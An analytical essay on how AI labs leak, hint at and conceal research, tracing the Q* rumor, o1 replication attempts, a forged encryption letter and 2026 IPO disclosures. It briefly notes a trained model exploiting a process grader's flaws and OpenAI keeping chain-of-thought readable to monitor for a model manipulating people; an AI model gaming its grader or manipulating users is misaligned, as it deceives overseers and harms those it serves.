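Rivals followed o1 faster than they had followed GPT-3, although OpenAI had told them much less about it. If a lack of information had been the main obstacle in both cases, they should have been slower. The likely reason is that o1 was cheaper to match, because a lab could start from a base model it already had. Matching GPT-3 had required an enormous pre-training run from scratch, and few companies then had the hardware and engineers for it. By 2024 there were also many more well-funded labs ready to try.

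The GPT-3 case also weakens the argument based on the 295 days without a rival. Meta took about 700 days to replicate a model that OpenAI had described in a paper. A lab that had redirected its research because of a newspaper story about Q*, without a description of the method, could reasonably have needed more than 295 days.

In the second case, two labs announced the same achievement almost together. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini. Two days is too little time to build such a system, so neither announcement can have prompted the other lab's work.

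The dates were close because the contest produces new problems once a year, and both labs had to wait for them. That schedule doesn't explain why both reached gold in the same year, but they had similar methods by then, and both could see how quickly models were improving on competition mathematics. Google DeepMind's silver-medal result in 2024, a year before the two announcements, had also shown that gold was within reach. OpenAI could have increased its efforts in response, so even here one lab's demonstration may have influenced the other.

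It is also hard to tell whether R1 and Kimi k1.5 were independent discoveries. The two papers came out simultaneously, so neither can have shaped the other, and both teams reported that they ended up without tree search or process reward models. But both teams had had access to o1 for the previous four months, and OpenAI had pointed them to reinforcement learning in its announcement.

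## Signals that misled

Most outsiders who tried to work out what was behind the Q* rumor expected OpenAI to be using tree search, process reward models, or both, but DeepSeek and Moonshot matched o1 without either. The rumor was true, but people were mostly wrong about the method. Other readers wrongly dismissed the rumor. A year after the rumor, press reports of disappointing training runs gave labs a reason to give up too early on building better base models.

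### What the name Q* suggested

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Suppose a program in state s takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little closer to r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With enough practice, the estimates approach the values for the best possible play, which textbooks write as Q*. A* is an algorithm for finding the shortest path through a graph, such as a road map. For each place n it could explore next, it adds the distance already traveled, g(n), to an estimate of the distance left, h(n), and continues from the place with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, it finds the shortest path.

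A* and Q-learning fit together well because A* needs an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and Q-learning can supply one. Forest Agostinelli and colleagues had used the name Q* in 2021 for a combination of the two that solved puzzles such as Rubik's Cube. In a language model, the search would run over partial solutions, and a learned score would determine which one to extend.

The forum post _Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough_ includes a reaction from Silas Alberti, who mentioned both plain Q-learning and its combination with A*, but called these ideas guesses. Another post in the same collection claimed that OpenAI had "likely solved planning/agentic behavior for small models" and could now scale it up. That claim seems to rest on little more than the project's name and a report of success at grade-school mathematics. The project's next name came from a box of strawberries,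 which shows that a code name is weak evidence about a method.

The guess was loosely right, since Q-learning is a kind of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1. But nothing in OpenAI's description of o1 requires A* or any other search program running alongside the model.

### Tree search in the replication papers

Academic teams began trying to reproduce o1 as soon as OpenAI announced it. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the first 26 days of one attempt, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The team studied eight sample chains of thought that OpenAI had published, the longest 18,751 tokens. They counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively," and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to map the reasoning in a math example. The model repeatedly backed out of dead ends, which looked to the team like a tree search.

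The researchers therefore built such trees by having a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model propose several next steps at each point. With three branches per step and a depth of ten, the last layer alone would contain 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps, so they used a process reward model to discard the bad ones. The open-source grader they tried first performed poorly on difficult problems, so they replaced it with OpenAI's o1-mini. A program then traced a path through each tree, including some incorrect steps, and GPT-4o rewrote the path as a continuous train of thought.

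The model scored 47.0% on 500 competition problems after training on 327 of these texts, compared with 38.6% after training on 327 solutions without the wrong turns. A second version of the model showed a similar gap, 42.8% against 34.8%. This is decent evidence that models benefit from seeing mistakes corrected, but weak evidence about how OpenAI trained o1, which scored 94.8% on a standard set of competition problems. DeepSeek had reached 51.7% on such problems in February, using reinforcement learning on a model from the same family. Qin and colleagues believed they had decoded a crucial component of o1, but admitted they lacked the evidence to verify their account of how its long thoughts work.

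In November the group reported a much simpler approach, distillation, which means training one model on text generated by another. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes this as cheaper and more reliable than building trees. The table compares the distilled model with two of OpenAI's.

| Model | 2024 AIME, problems solved out of 30 | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| The group's distilled model | 13 | 87.2% |
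| o1-preview | 12 | 85.5% |
| o1-mini | 21 | 90.0% |

A lead of one problem out of 30 could easily be chance, and the distilled model was well behind o1-mini on the AIME. The group had also switched to a much larger base model, so distillation does not explain all of the improvement over its October scores. But the result shows that a team that guessed wrong about OpenAI's method could recover by training on o1's answers once OpenAI sold access to the model, without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

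In December 2024, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory pointed out in *Scaling of Search and Learning* that distillation is limited because the student can't go much beyond its teacher. They proposed a road map to o1 with four parts: a well-prepared starting model, a source of rewards, search, and learning from what the search finds. They believed search was crucial in both training and answering, and argued that long chains of thought create so many possible continuations that simple sampling may be inefficient. They cited AlphaGo and an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, which names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

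Zeng and colleagues defined search so broadly that their claim is harder to refute than it first appears. Their definition includes ordinary trial and error in reinforcement learning and a model revising one answer several times, so R1 counts as searching too. The dispute was over whether a lab needs a separate program that builds a tree of partial solutions and scores its branches. They devoted much of their discussion to such programs. They also warned that more search could make answers worse if it led to text unlike anything the reward model had seen in training.

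By then Lambert had changed his mind about his November 2023 theory, which combined a tree of reasoning steps with a process reward model. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, published a week before the December 2024 NeurIPS conference, he described o1 as "one wacky, wonderful, long chain of thought." He also complained that OpenAI's presentation of o1 had made people think it used search. OpenAI's sample chains of thought did lead Qin's team to think so, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

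### What DeepSeek and Moonshot found

DeepSeek's researchers tried both of the suspected methods early in R1's development, and *DeepSeek-R1* explains why they dropped them. A process reward model grades each step of an answer, so it needs training data with each step marked right or wrong. Models didn't mark the steps accurately enough, and there were too many for people to mark by hand. The model being trained could also exploit the grader's flaws, and keeping ahead of it would have meant retraining the grader, which takes additional resources. The team still found such a grader useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the computing power during large-scale reinforcement learning.

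DeepSeek's researchers copied AlphaGo's training loop for tree search. They prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, and a second model, called a value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was. They trained both models on the solutions the search found, then repeated the process. They limited how far the tree could grow from each point to keep it manageable, but this sometimes left the model stuck with a mediocre solution. The bigger problem was that they could not get the value model to keep improving on text, which is how AlphaGo had improved at Go.

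Moonshot didn't use the same components either. Kimi Team reported that k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME and 96.2% on MATH-500, and reached the 94th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site. It said these results matched o1's. The method also needed no value function, which matters for the guess about Q* because a Q-value is the output of one kind of value function. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm also works without a separate value model. Two labs had therefore matched o1 without either of the components people had inferred from the name Q*.

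Neither result proves that OpenAI avoided these methods. Two labs can reach similar scores with different methods, and OpenAI has not published o1's full training method. Tree search can also help after training. DeepSeek's researchers noted that R1 sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning, and that a vote among several attempts raises its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. They thought tree search could complement long reasoning in the same way.

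Later work returned to an idea similar to the popular guess. *DeepSearch*, published in September 2025, uses tree search during training and gives each step a q-value. It chooses where to continue by comparing the unexplored ends of the whole tree, much as A* does, instead of always working down from the root. A lab that studied tree search in 2023 because of the rumor may have been wrong about OpenAI but early to an approach that later research took up.

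### How much of the detour came from the rumor

The slides of *o1 tutorial* provide some direct evidence that rumors influenced the replication work. They sort the possible explanations of o1 into "clues" and "suspects," and list "Rumors from social media" as a source, alongside published papers and conversations with experts. These sources were not independent. The acknowledgments include Lambert; Charlie Snell, whose study compared ways of using test-time compute; and Noah Goodman, the STaR co-creator whom Reuters had interviewed about Strawberry. A researcher who heard the same theory from an expert, a paper and a post on X might have been hearing it from the same small group of people.

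Published work would have pointed most teams toward the same methods anyway. OpenAI reported in a May 2023 paper that grading each step "significantly outperforms" grading only the answer when training models on hard mathematics problems. When the Q* story broke, Mark Riedl noted that many papers from the previous six months had combined language models with some kind of tree or graph search. AlphaGo had made tree search famous years earlier.

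The teams' explanations fit this history. Qin's team cited o1's sample thoughts, DeepSeek's researchers cited AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, and Zeng's team cited AlphaGo and Sutton. Researchers may be reluctant to credit gossip in a paper, so the rumor could have mattered more than they acknowledged. The rumor probably drew attention to existing ideas, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but it is unlikely to have started the detour. OpenAI's publications did more than the name Q* to suggest step grading.

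### The people who stopped believing in Q*

Some well-informed readers soon decided that Q* was not worth discussing. One commenter on the forum post wrote that with "nothing leaking or confirming Q*, I'm increasingly skeptical of its relevance." The commenter reasoned that more details should have come out if OpenAI staff were discussing and demonstrating something so important across the company. The garbled reports about Mira Murati's message were another reason for doubt. The commenter allowed that there might be a real system, but thought people had hyped it and tied it to a scandal it had little to do with.

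The commenter was probably right about the scandal. The argument about leaks was reasonable too, because a lack of further news is evidence. In the earlier example, a press report raised a lab's estimate that a direction works to 36%. Suppose another leak would follow within a few weeks 60% of the time if the direction works, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Silence is then 0.4/0.7 times as likely if the direction works as if it doesn't, and the estimate falls to about 24%. For a reader who thinks a working direction would leak 95% of the time, it falls to about 4%.

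The commenter was wrong to expect more leaks so soon. Reuters did not publish more about the project until July 2024, nearly eight months after its first story. OpenAI's staff also disagreed about how much the result mattered, so even a well-connected outsider might have heard little excitement. The commenter seems to have judged the project by whether it was "cosmically important," but a method can be worth copying even if it is far less important than that.

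Another remark in the thread has held up better. The commenter complained that nobody had shown even 1% as much interest in OpenAI's earlier research on proving theorems and grading reasoning steps. A rival who ignored the rumor but read those papers would have learned more about OpenAI's interests than someone who argued about the name. But they wouldn't have learned from the papers that OpenAI had since got much better results.

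### The forged letter

In the same thread, someone asked about an image that supposedly showed the staff letter to OpenAI's board, and hoped the letter was "just a troll." According to the image, the AI had broken AES-192, a widely trusted form of encryption, with mathematics that people could not understand, and had proposed a better design for itself.

A letter claiming that OpenAI's Q* could break strong encryption was almost certainly a hoax. An anonymous user posted it on the message board 4chan within hours of the first press reports on Q*. Neither Reuters nor The Information reported anything similar, and breaking strong encryption is far harder than the grade-school arithmetic attributed to Q*. People who believed the letter doubted that a prankster would know its obscure technical details, especially a reference to Tundra, a code-breaking project of the US National Security Agency.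 But Der Spiegel had published the agency's documents on Tundra in 2014, so anyone could have looked it up.

Details are evidence that a leak is genuine only if a forger would struggle to invent or find them. The real reports contained such details, including the names of Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, whom OpenAI later credited for o1. The letter's details could make it look genuine, but a forger had every reason to include them, so they should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether it was.

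The forgery probably didn't redirect any lab's research, since it contained no method competitors could use and specialists had good reason to reject its claim. It may have done more harm by discrediting the real story, because a busy research manager who saw that story alongside the encryption story could easily have dismissed both.

### Reports that pre-training had slowed

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic had also been disappointed by new models. Ilya Sutskever, a well-known researcher, lent support to these anonymous accounts when he spoke to Reuters about a plateau.

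Sam Altman answered by posting "there is no wall" on X. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, conceded more that December, saying that progress would get harder because the easy gains were gone. Both men's companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and neither man published measurements that would settle the matter.

The narrower of the reports' two claims, that certain models had fallen short of their makers' hopes, was probably true. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By the company's figures, it solved 36.7% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was much better at mathematics than GPT-4o, but reinforcement learning had achieved far more for less money.

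The broader claim was that pre-training was close to its limit. In January 2025, Kimi Team and colleagues gave a version of it as a reason for their work, writing that the supply of training data limits pre-training. But DeepSeek's experiments suggested that reinforcement learning depends on good pre-training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team failed with an early 7-billion-parameter model but had more success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model of the same size that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 7.9%. The researchers thought further progress might need stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning.

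Google's Gemini 3 was the strongest evidence against the broader claim. When Google released it in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pre-training and post-training, and said the jump from the previous version was as large as any his team had seen. He was promoting his own product, but Mark Chen said soon afterwards that OpenAI had also been strengthening its pre-training. The models of 2026 are harder to interpret because their scores don't show how much each stage of training contributed, and labs rarely publish how they divided their computing power among those stages.

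A lab that moved computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning in the winter of 2024 would have made a good decision, even if an exaggerated story prompted it, but then neglecting its base models throughout 2025 would have been a mistake.

### What a wrong signal costs followers

A false hint can be expensive for the illustrative lab with four possible recipes. Suppose that after the press report, a second rumor convinces the lab that the answer must be one of two recipes based on tree search. The lab expects to gain about $16 million by trying them. If the rumor is wrong, it spends $100 million on two failures. It can still try the other two recipes, but it may instead decide that the whole direction is unsound and give up its chance at the $300 million prize.

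The detours after o1 seem to have been fairly short. Qin's team had moved from trees to distillation by November. DeepSeek spent time on both unsuccessful methods and still released a preview 69 days after o1-preview, though some of those experiments may have come earlier. A wrong guess delays a team less when it can test several methods at once and already has a rival's product to compare its results with.

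A rival's wrong guess about the leading lab's method gives that lab little protection, because its advantage starts to shrink as soon as any rival finds a working method, and shrinks faster if that rival publishes. Suppose each of seven rivals independently has a 60% chance of following a false hint. The chance that all seven do so is 0.6⁷, or about 3%. The true figure would be higher, because labs that read the same papers and posts are likely to make the same mistakes.

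Labs' disbelief in the Q* reports probably protected OpenAI's lead for longer than their misreadings did. A lab that tried tree search because of Q* at least had people working on reasoning, whereas a lab that dismissed the reports had no reason to start. Moonshot and the lab that hired an unimpressed OpenAI researcher both waited for o1 before starting.

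## Whether labs send signals on purpose

OpenAI probably benefited when competitors dismissed or misread the Q* reports, but that doesn't mean it planned their mistakes. Lambert hinted at a plan in the headline of his article on o1, which called the idea that the model used search a "PSYOP" (psychological operation). Such an accusation combines three claims: labs hint deliberately, they do so to influence rivals, and the hints succeed.

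Labs clearly do hint on purpose. Mark Chen chose to tell an interviewer that OpenAI had unreleased models as good as Gemini 3. It is harder to say whom he wanted to influence, because OpenAI's customers, investors and staff had all just seen Google's new model.

Unintended signals can also change a rival's plans. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023, in The Atlantic) reports that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing rumors that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. The rumor affected a product launch more than research, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to want OpenAI to hear it.

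### When outsiders can believe a hint

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker wants the listener to believe something slightly false. Suppose a lab's progress is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lab wants outsiders to place it 0.1 higher than it is. If outsiders trusted exact figures, the lab would add 0.1 to each one, so outsiders don't trust exact figures.

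Suppose a lab's progress is measured from 0 to 1 and the lab wants outsiders to overestimate it by 0.1. The most it can credibly tell them is whether its progress is below or above 0.3. Outsiders then estimate the middle of the range they are told, 0.15 or 0.65. A lab at exactly 0.3 would like them to estimate 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Every other lab prefers the true message. If the lab wants outsiders to overestimate by 0.25 or more, nothing it says is informative. An executive may therefore be vague because nobody would believe anything more precise.

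Cheap talk aimed only at rivals should tell them very little. A lab that wants its rivals to give up will claim a big lead whether or not it has one, and a lab that fears imitation will deny having anything worth copying. Public statements can be more credible. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second listener can sometimes keep a speaker honest. For instance, a lab that exaggerates to impress investors may also encourage competitors to start the same research.

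Outside tests are more convincing than cryptic messages for a reason that Spence (1973) explained in *Job Market Signaling*. Employers can learn something from a degree even if it taught nothing useful, provided that more productive workers find it easier to get. With invented numbers, suppose a lab gains $100 million in investment if outsiders believe it has a working method. A lab with the method can pass an independent test for $10 million, but a lab without it would have to spend $150 million to fake a pass, so only the lab with the method will take the test. Because either lab could post a cryptic message for free, a message wouldn't show outsiders which lab has the method.

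### Announcing early and showing progress

A preannouncement can benefit a lab even if no rival changes its research. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models users who benefit from choosing the same technology as everyone else. When they hear that a new technology is coming, some wait for it, and the old one may never gain enough users to survive. Developers might similarly put off building on one company's AI model if they hear that a better one is coming. The effect is probably weaker in AI, since developers can usually switch models fairly easily.

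In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao studied "vaporware," software that a company announces long before it is ready. Companies often miss release dates by mistake, but the data were consistent with some companies deliberately announcing too early to keep competitors out of a market.

Research on disclosure during a race is closer to the situation of AI labs. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill (2008) considered a firm that can reveal partial progress to a rival. Doing so shows commitment to the project, which may persuade the rival to quit, but it also gives the rival knowledge to use. Baker and Mezzetti (2005) described another motive in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*. A patent has to cover something new, so publishing results makes a patent harder to get, and a firm that is behind can publish to prolong the race. This motive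 matters less for language models, because labs protect their training methods mainly through secrecy.

A lab will find it hard to scare off a rival by demonstrating success, because the demonstration also shows that the direction works. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a rival with a known recipe would still make an attempt after a release unless the prize for coming second was below about $55 million. To deter it, the releasing lab would have to convince it that more than four-fifths of the original prize was gone. A rival that had to search through four recipes would give up once a little over half of the prize was gone.

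A lab that wants to discourage rivals has reason to show its results and hide its method, as OpenAI did with o1. But a lab that only wants to slow down imitators would also hide its method, so OpenAI's secrecy doesn't show which aim it had. If OpenAI hoped to discourage rivals, it failed, since seven of them released reasoning models within six months.

### Three signals from OpenAI

On August 7, 2024, Sam Altman posted a photo of strawberries on X with the words "i love summer in the garden." Reuters had published OpenAI's code name Strawberry the month before, and OpenAI released o1-preview 36 days after the post. Altman surely knew how people would read the photo. He also replied "amazing tbh" to an anonymous account posting excited claims about Strawberry, so he was at least happy to join in the speculation.

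OpenAI was seeking new investment that summer and raised $6.6 billion in October. The Information reported in August that the company had also shown Strawberry to US national security officials. But a lab can give major investors and officials a private demonstration, and they learn far more from that than from a photo of strawberries. The post was more useful for reaching customers and possible recruits. Rivals who had read the Reuters story learned almost nothing from the post.

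On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced much more informative results for its next reasoning model, o3. The company had given the model to ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI systems on visual puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% on a set of unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI also reported 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored no more than 2%.

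The FrontierMath score was weaker evidence than the ARC Prize result because OpenAI measured it itself. The company had also paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, later said it should have been more open about this arrangement.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, 117 days after announcing it. The released model scored 53% at a medium setting in ARC Prize's test, and ARC Prize said OpenAI had confirmed that it was not the model tested in December. Epoch's test on FrontierMath gave about 10%, although it used a newer version of the benchmark and a different setup. The December results were evidence of what OpenAI could do with a lot of computing power, but a poor guide to what customers would get.

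Rivals learned from OpenAI's o3 announcement that reinforcement learning was still producing large gains three months after o1, which gave them a reason to invest more in it. The announcement was therefore a risky move if OpenAI wanted them to give up. It came on the last of 12 weekdays of announcements that OpenAI had scheduled at the start of December, so its date is weak evidence of a response to Google, which had released its first reasoning model the day before. OpenAI could still have decided late what to show that day.

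On January 20, 2025, Altman tried to lower expectations, writing on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and asking people to "chill and cut your expectations 100x." He had helped raise those expectations two weeks earlier, when he wrote in an essay that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Axios had also just reported that he was due to brief US officials at the end of the month (VandeHei and Allen, 2025, *Coming soon: Ph.D.-level super-agents*).

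A denial from an executive who usually gains from excitement is more believable than a boast. Altman more likely wanted to keep customers from being disappointed by OpenAI's next releases than to make rivals relax, since rivals had seen the o3 scores only a month before.

The table lists ways each signal could have served OpenAI with each audience. It doesn't show that OpenAI had all of these audiences in mind.

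| Audience | Strawberry photo | o3 results | Request to "chill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Publicity during fundraising | Evidence of continued progress | Less risk of a letdown |
| Recruits | A hint of exciting work | Strong evidence of successful research | Little |
| Customers | Interest in the next product | A reason to wait for o3 | Realistic expectations |
| Governments | Little | Partly checked evidence of rapid progress | Reassurance that AGI was not imminent |
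| Rivals | Almost nothing new | Evidence that the approach was still improving | A weak reason to relax |

### What direct evidence of intent looks like

Internal documents can settle a question about motive. In a 1995 opinion in *United States v. Microsoft*, Judge Stanley Sporkin cited a Microsoft employee's self-evaluation. The employee took credit for a plan to announce programming tools early to reduce the advantage its competitor Borland had from being first. A similar document from an AI lab would be strong evidence that the lab sends signals to influence rivals.

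OpenAI's founders had competitors in mind when they chose what to say publicly about the lab's funding. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI published in response to a 2024 lawsuit from its co-founder Elon Musk, Musk argued against announcing that the new lab had $100 million. He suggested $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending." OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The founders probably cared most about how the number would sound to researchers and donors, who would have had little reason to join a hopeless project.

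Ilya Sutskever was more explicit in an email to Musk in January 2016. He wrote that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as the lab got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied, "Yup." The exchange is direct evidence that OpenAI's founders saw openness partly as a way to attract staff. But neither man was discussing how to mislead or redirect a competitor, and both emails were written long before Q*.

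Sutskever also testified in the lawsuit in October 2025. He described a memo he had written for the board in 2023, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. A reader who believes the accusation might be more suspicious of Altman's public hints, but it concerns how he treated colleagues, so it doesn't show whom he meant the hints for.

Altman and Noam Brown both described apparent leaks about OpenAI's reasoning work as unwelcome. They would probably have said much the same if they had arranged the leaks themselves, so their remarks are only weak evidence that the leaks were unintentional.

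The way labs punish leaks is better evidence because they lose staff when they do it. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner disputed this in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had shared a document about safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information.

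OpenAI also used its contracts to discourage former staff from talking. In May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people leaving the company risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. OpenAI dropped the threat after the story came out.

These measures show that labs do not want employees to decide for themselves what to reveal, but they don't rule out deliberate hints by executives. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Musk's company xAI, included its unreleased Grok 3 in a public ranking of models. He said xAI told him to delete the post or be fired, so he resigned. Musk had already discussed Grok 3 in public, so if De Kraker's account is accurate, xAI objected to losing control of information even when some of it was already public.

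### Could a lab plant a false leak?

Technology companies have deliberately leaked true information to the press. Martellaro (2010), a former marketing manager at Apple, described how this worked there in The Mac Observer's *How Apple Does Controlled Leaks*. An executive would ask a manager to call a trusted journalist, mention some information in passing, and put nothing in writing. Martellaro thought a recent story about the price of Apple's upcoming tablet was such a leak, and suggested that one purpose may have been to confuse a competitor.

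If AI labs do the same, they may leave no documents, so a lack of documents is only weak evidence against the practice. But Martellaro described releasing real information. A lab that planted a false story would take a bigger risk, because the journalist might find out and stop trusting the lab.

A lab could fake a leak for several reasons. A false story about its methods could lead a rival to waste computing power. Frequent false stories about breakthroughs could also protect the lab from whistleblowers, since the public might ignore a real warning after hearing many fake ones. These motives have led some people to suspect that labs run the anonymous accounts that post about AI. The suspicion is hard to disprove, but a prankster who wants attention would post the same things.

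The Q* story is unlikely to have been a planted leak. It suggested that Altman's dismissal had involved a danger to humanity, which OpenAI would hardly have wanted in the news the day after his return. The forged letter about encryption spread with no sign that a lab had written it. Jimmy Apples, the anonymous account that claimed OpenAI had achieved AGI, also mentioned the code name "Zero" in connection with the Q* letter, according to The Decoder. The Information had reported on the GPT-Zero project, so the account could have learned the name from the news. None of these episodes is a documented case of a lab planting a false leak.

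### How stock offerings affected what labs could say

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared to sell shares to the public, so their executives had investors to impress and new legal limits on how they could do it. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in the Straight Arrow News article *Why AI CEOs are rewriting their workforce predictions ahead of IPOs* that ordinary investors "will buy the story, not the model." Alan Smeaton, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, saw the AI CEOs' bold predictions and reversals as attempts to stay in the headlines before going public. He thought Anthropic's statements about safety and ethics also worked as advertising. Neither man claimed to know what the executives intended, but a wish to attract investors could explain many of their remarks even if none were meant for rival labs.

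US law restricts what a company can say before an initial public offering (IPO). During this "quiet period", executives are supposed to avoid public statements that could promote the shares outside the official prospectus. CNA's *When IPOs go wrong* describes two breaches from 2004. Google's founders gave an interview to Playboy, and the company had to include the whole article in its filing. Salesforce had to delay its offering by a month after its chief executive let a New York Times reporter follow him for a day.

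During the quiet period, a company can still publish the factual information it normally gives customers, so an AI lab can launch a model and report its benchmark scores. A hint about a coming breakthrough is riskier because it is a forecast and could persuade people to buy shares.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, known as an S-1, in early June. Its announcement was a few sentences long, gave no price or number of shares, and cited Rule 135, which allows such brief notices. Confidential filing keeps financial details from rivals as well as the public, as Saini and Wang (2026) noted in *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*.

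OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on June 8. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). This is a rare case of a lab giving its reason for a disclosure, though the information was about its finances, not its research.

The Information obtained messages to OpenAI's staff, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO* summarizes. Sam Altman had written that the sooner AI systems seemed likely to start building better AI systems, the more sense it might make to delay the company's public offering. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had told employees that a model code-named 5.6 would be a "meaningful improvement" on GPT-5.5. Rivals could learn a rough release date and a vague claim about quality from the messages, but no method. It is hard to tell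 whether this was a leak or a hint, because an executive who writes to a whole company must expect some messages to get out.

Both chief executives still talked about AI in general during the quiet period. In an interview on September 12, Altman ruled out a 2026 offering and said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Fortune). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in an essay published the same day, while the regulator still had his company's draft.

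Anthropic was more careful with questions about the offering itself. It published its prospectus on October 26, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). When a columnist asked about the document for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company declined to comment, citing quiet-period rules. Executives do not always follow legal advice to be cautious. Elon Musk posted details of a deal between SpaceX and Anthropic around the time of SpaceX's own offering, according to Campbell's *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*.

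A prospectus is a much more credible signal than a post on X because investors can sue over false statements in it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's central business plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI. He says Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Competitors could take this as fairly reliable evidence of where Anthropic intends to spend its money, though not of whether the plan will work. They can learn less from the nearly 100 pages of risk warnings, since companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

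Rolfes thought Anthropic had done OpenAI a favor by filing first. He told Saini and Wang that OpenAI could now watch how investors reacted to a rival's audited accounts before setting its own price. But Anthropic was disclosing the accounts only because the law required it to if it wanted to sell shares.

Anthropic also tried hard to stop unauthorized disclosures. It told some of its 22 banks to assign no more than four people to the deal, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). Most of the banks had to read documents on a platform that recorded who opened each page and printed the reader's name on it. Reuters still reported details of the draft nearly four weeks before Anthropic published it. Given these precautions, Anthropic's leaders probably did not want that story out, but this is little evidence of how the company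 treats hints about research.

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised in a statement to take as long as necessary to make sure the company's systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). On November 30, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stricter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of certain models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Governments were the obvious audience, but rivals also learn from such remarks that the unreleased models exist.

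Now that Anthropic is public, shareholders can sue it if an executive knowingly makes a false claim that moves the share price, which makes its hints somewhat more believable than before. Private investors can also sue OpenAI for fraud, but it has no publicly traded shares whose price would fall as soon as a boast proved false. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027.

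## How labs keep results secret, how that fails, and what silence reveals

While their executives were hinting at unreleased models, the same labs were making it harder for rivals to learn how those models worked.

### Hiding the chain of thought

When OpenAI launched o1, customers could read only a model-written summary of its chain of thought. OpenAI said it hid the raw text to protect its competitive advantage, to improve the user's experience, and to be able to monitor the text for signs of problems, such as a model manipulating someone. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can write its thoughts freely. OpenAI therefore could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies, and it did not want to show customers text without that training.

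In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. DeepSeek's later experiments showed how much a smaller model can gain from such training, so the worry was reasonable.

Hiding the text protected part of o1's method, but the scores OpenAI published the same day showed that the model worked. Even that protection was incomplete, since the team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University was training a model on o1's output within about two months.

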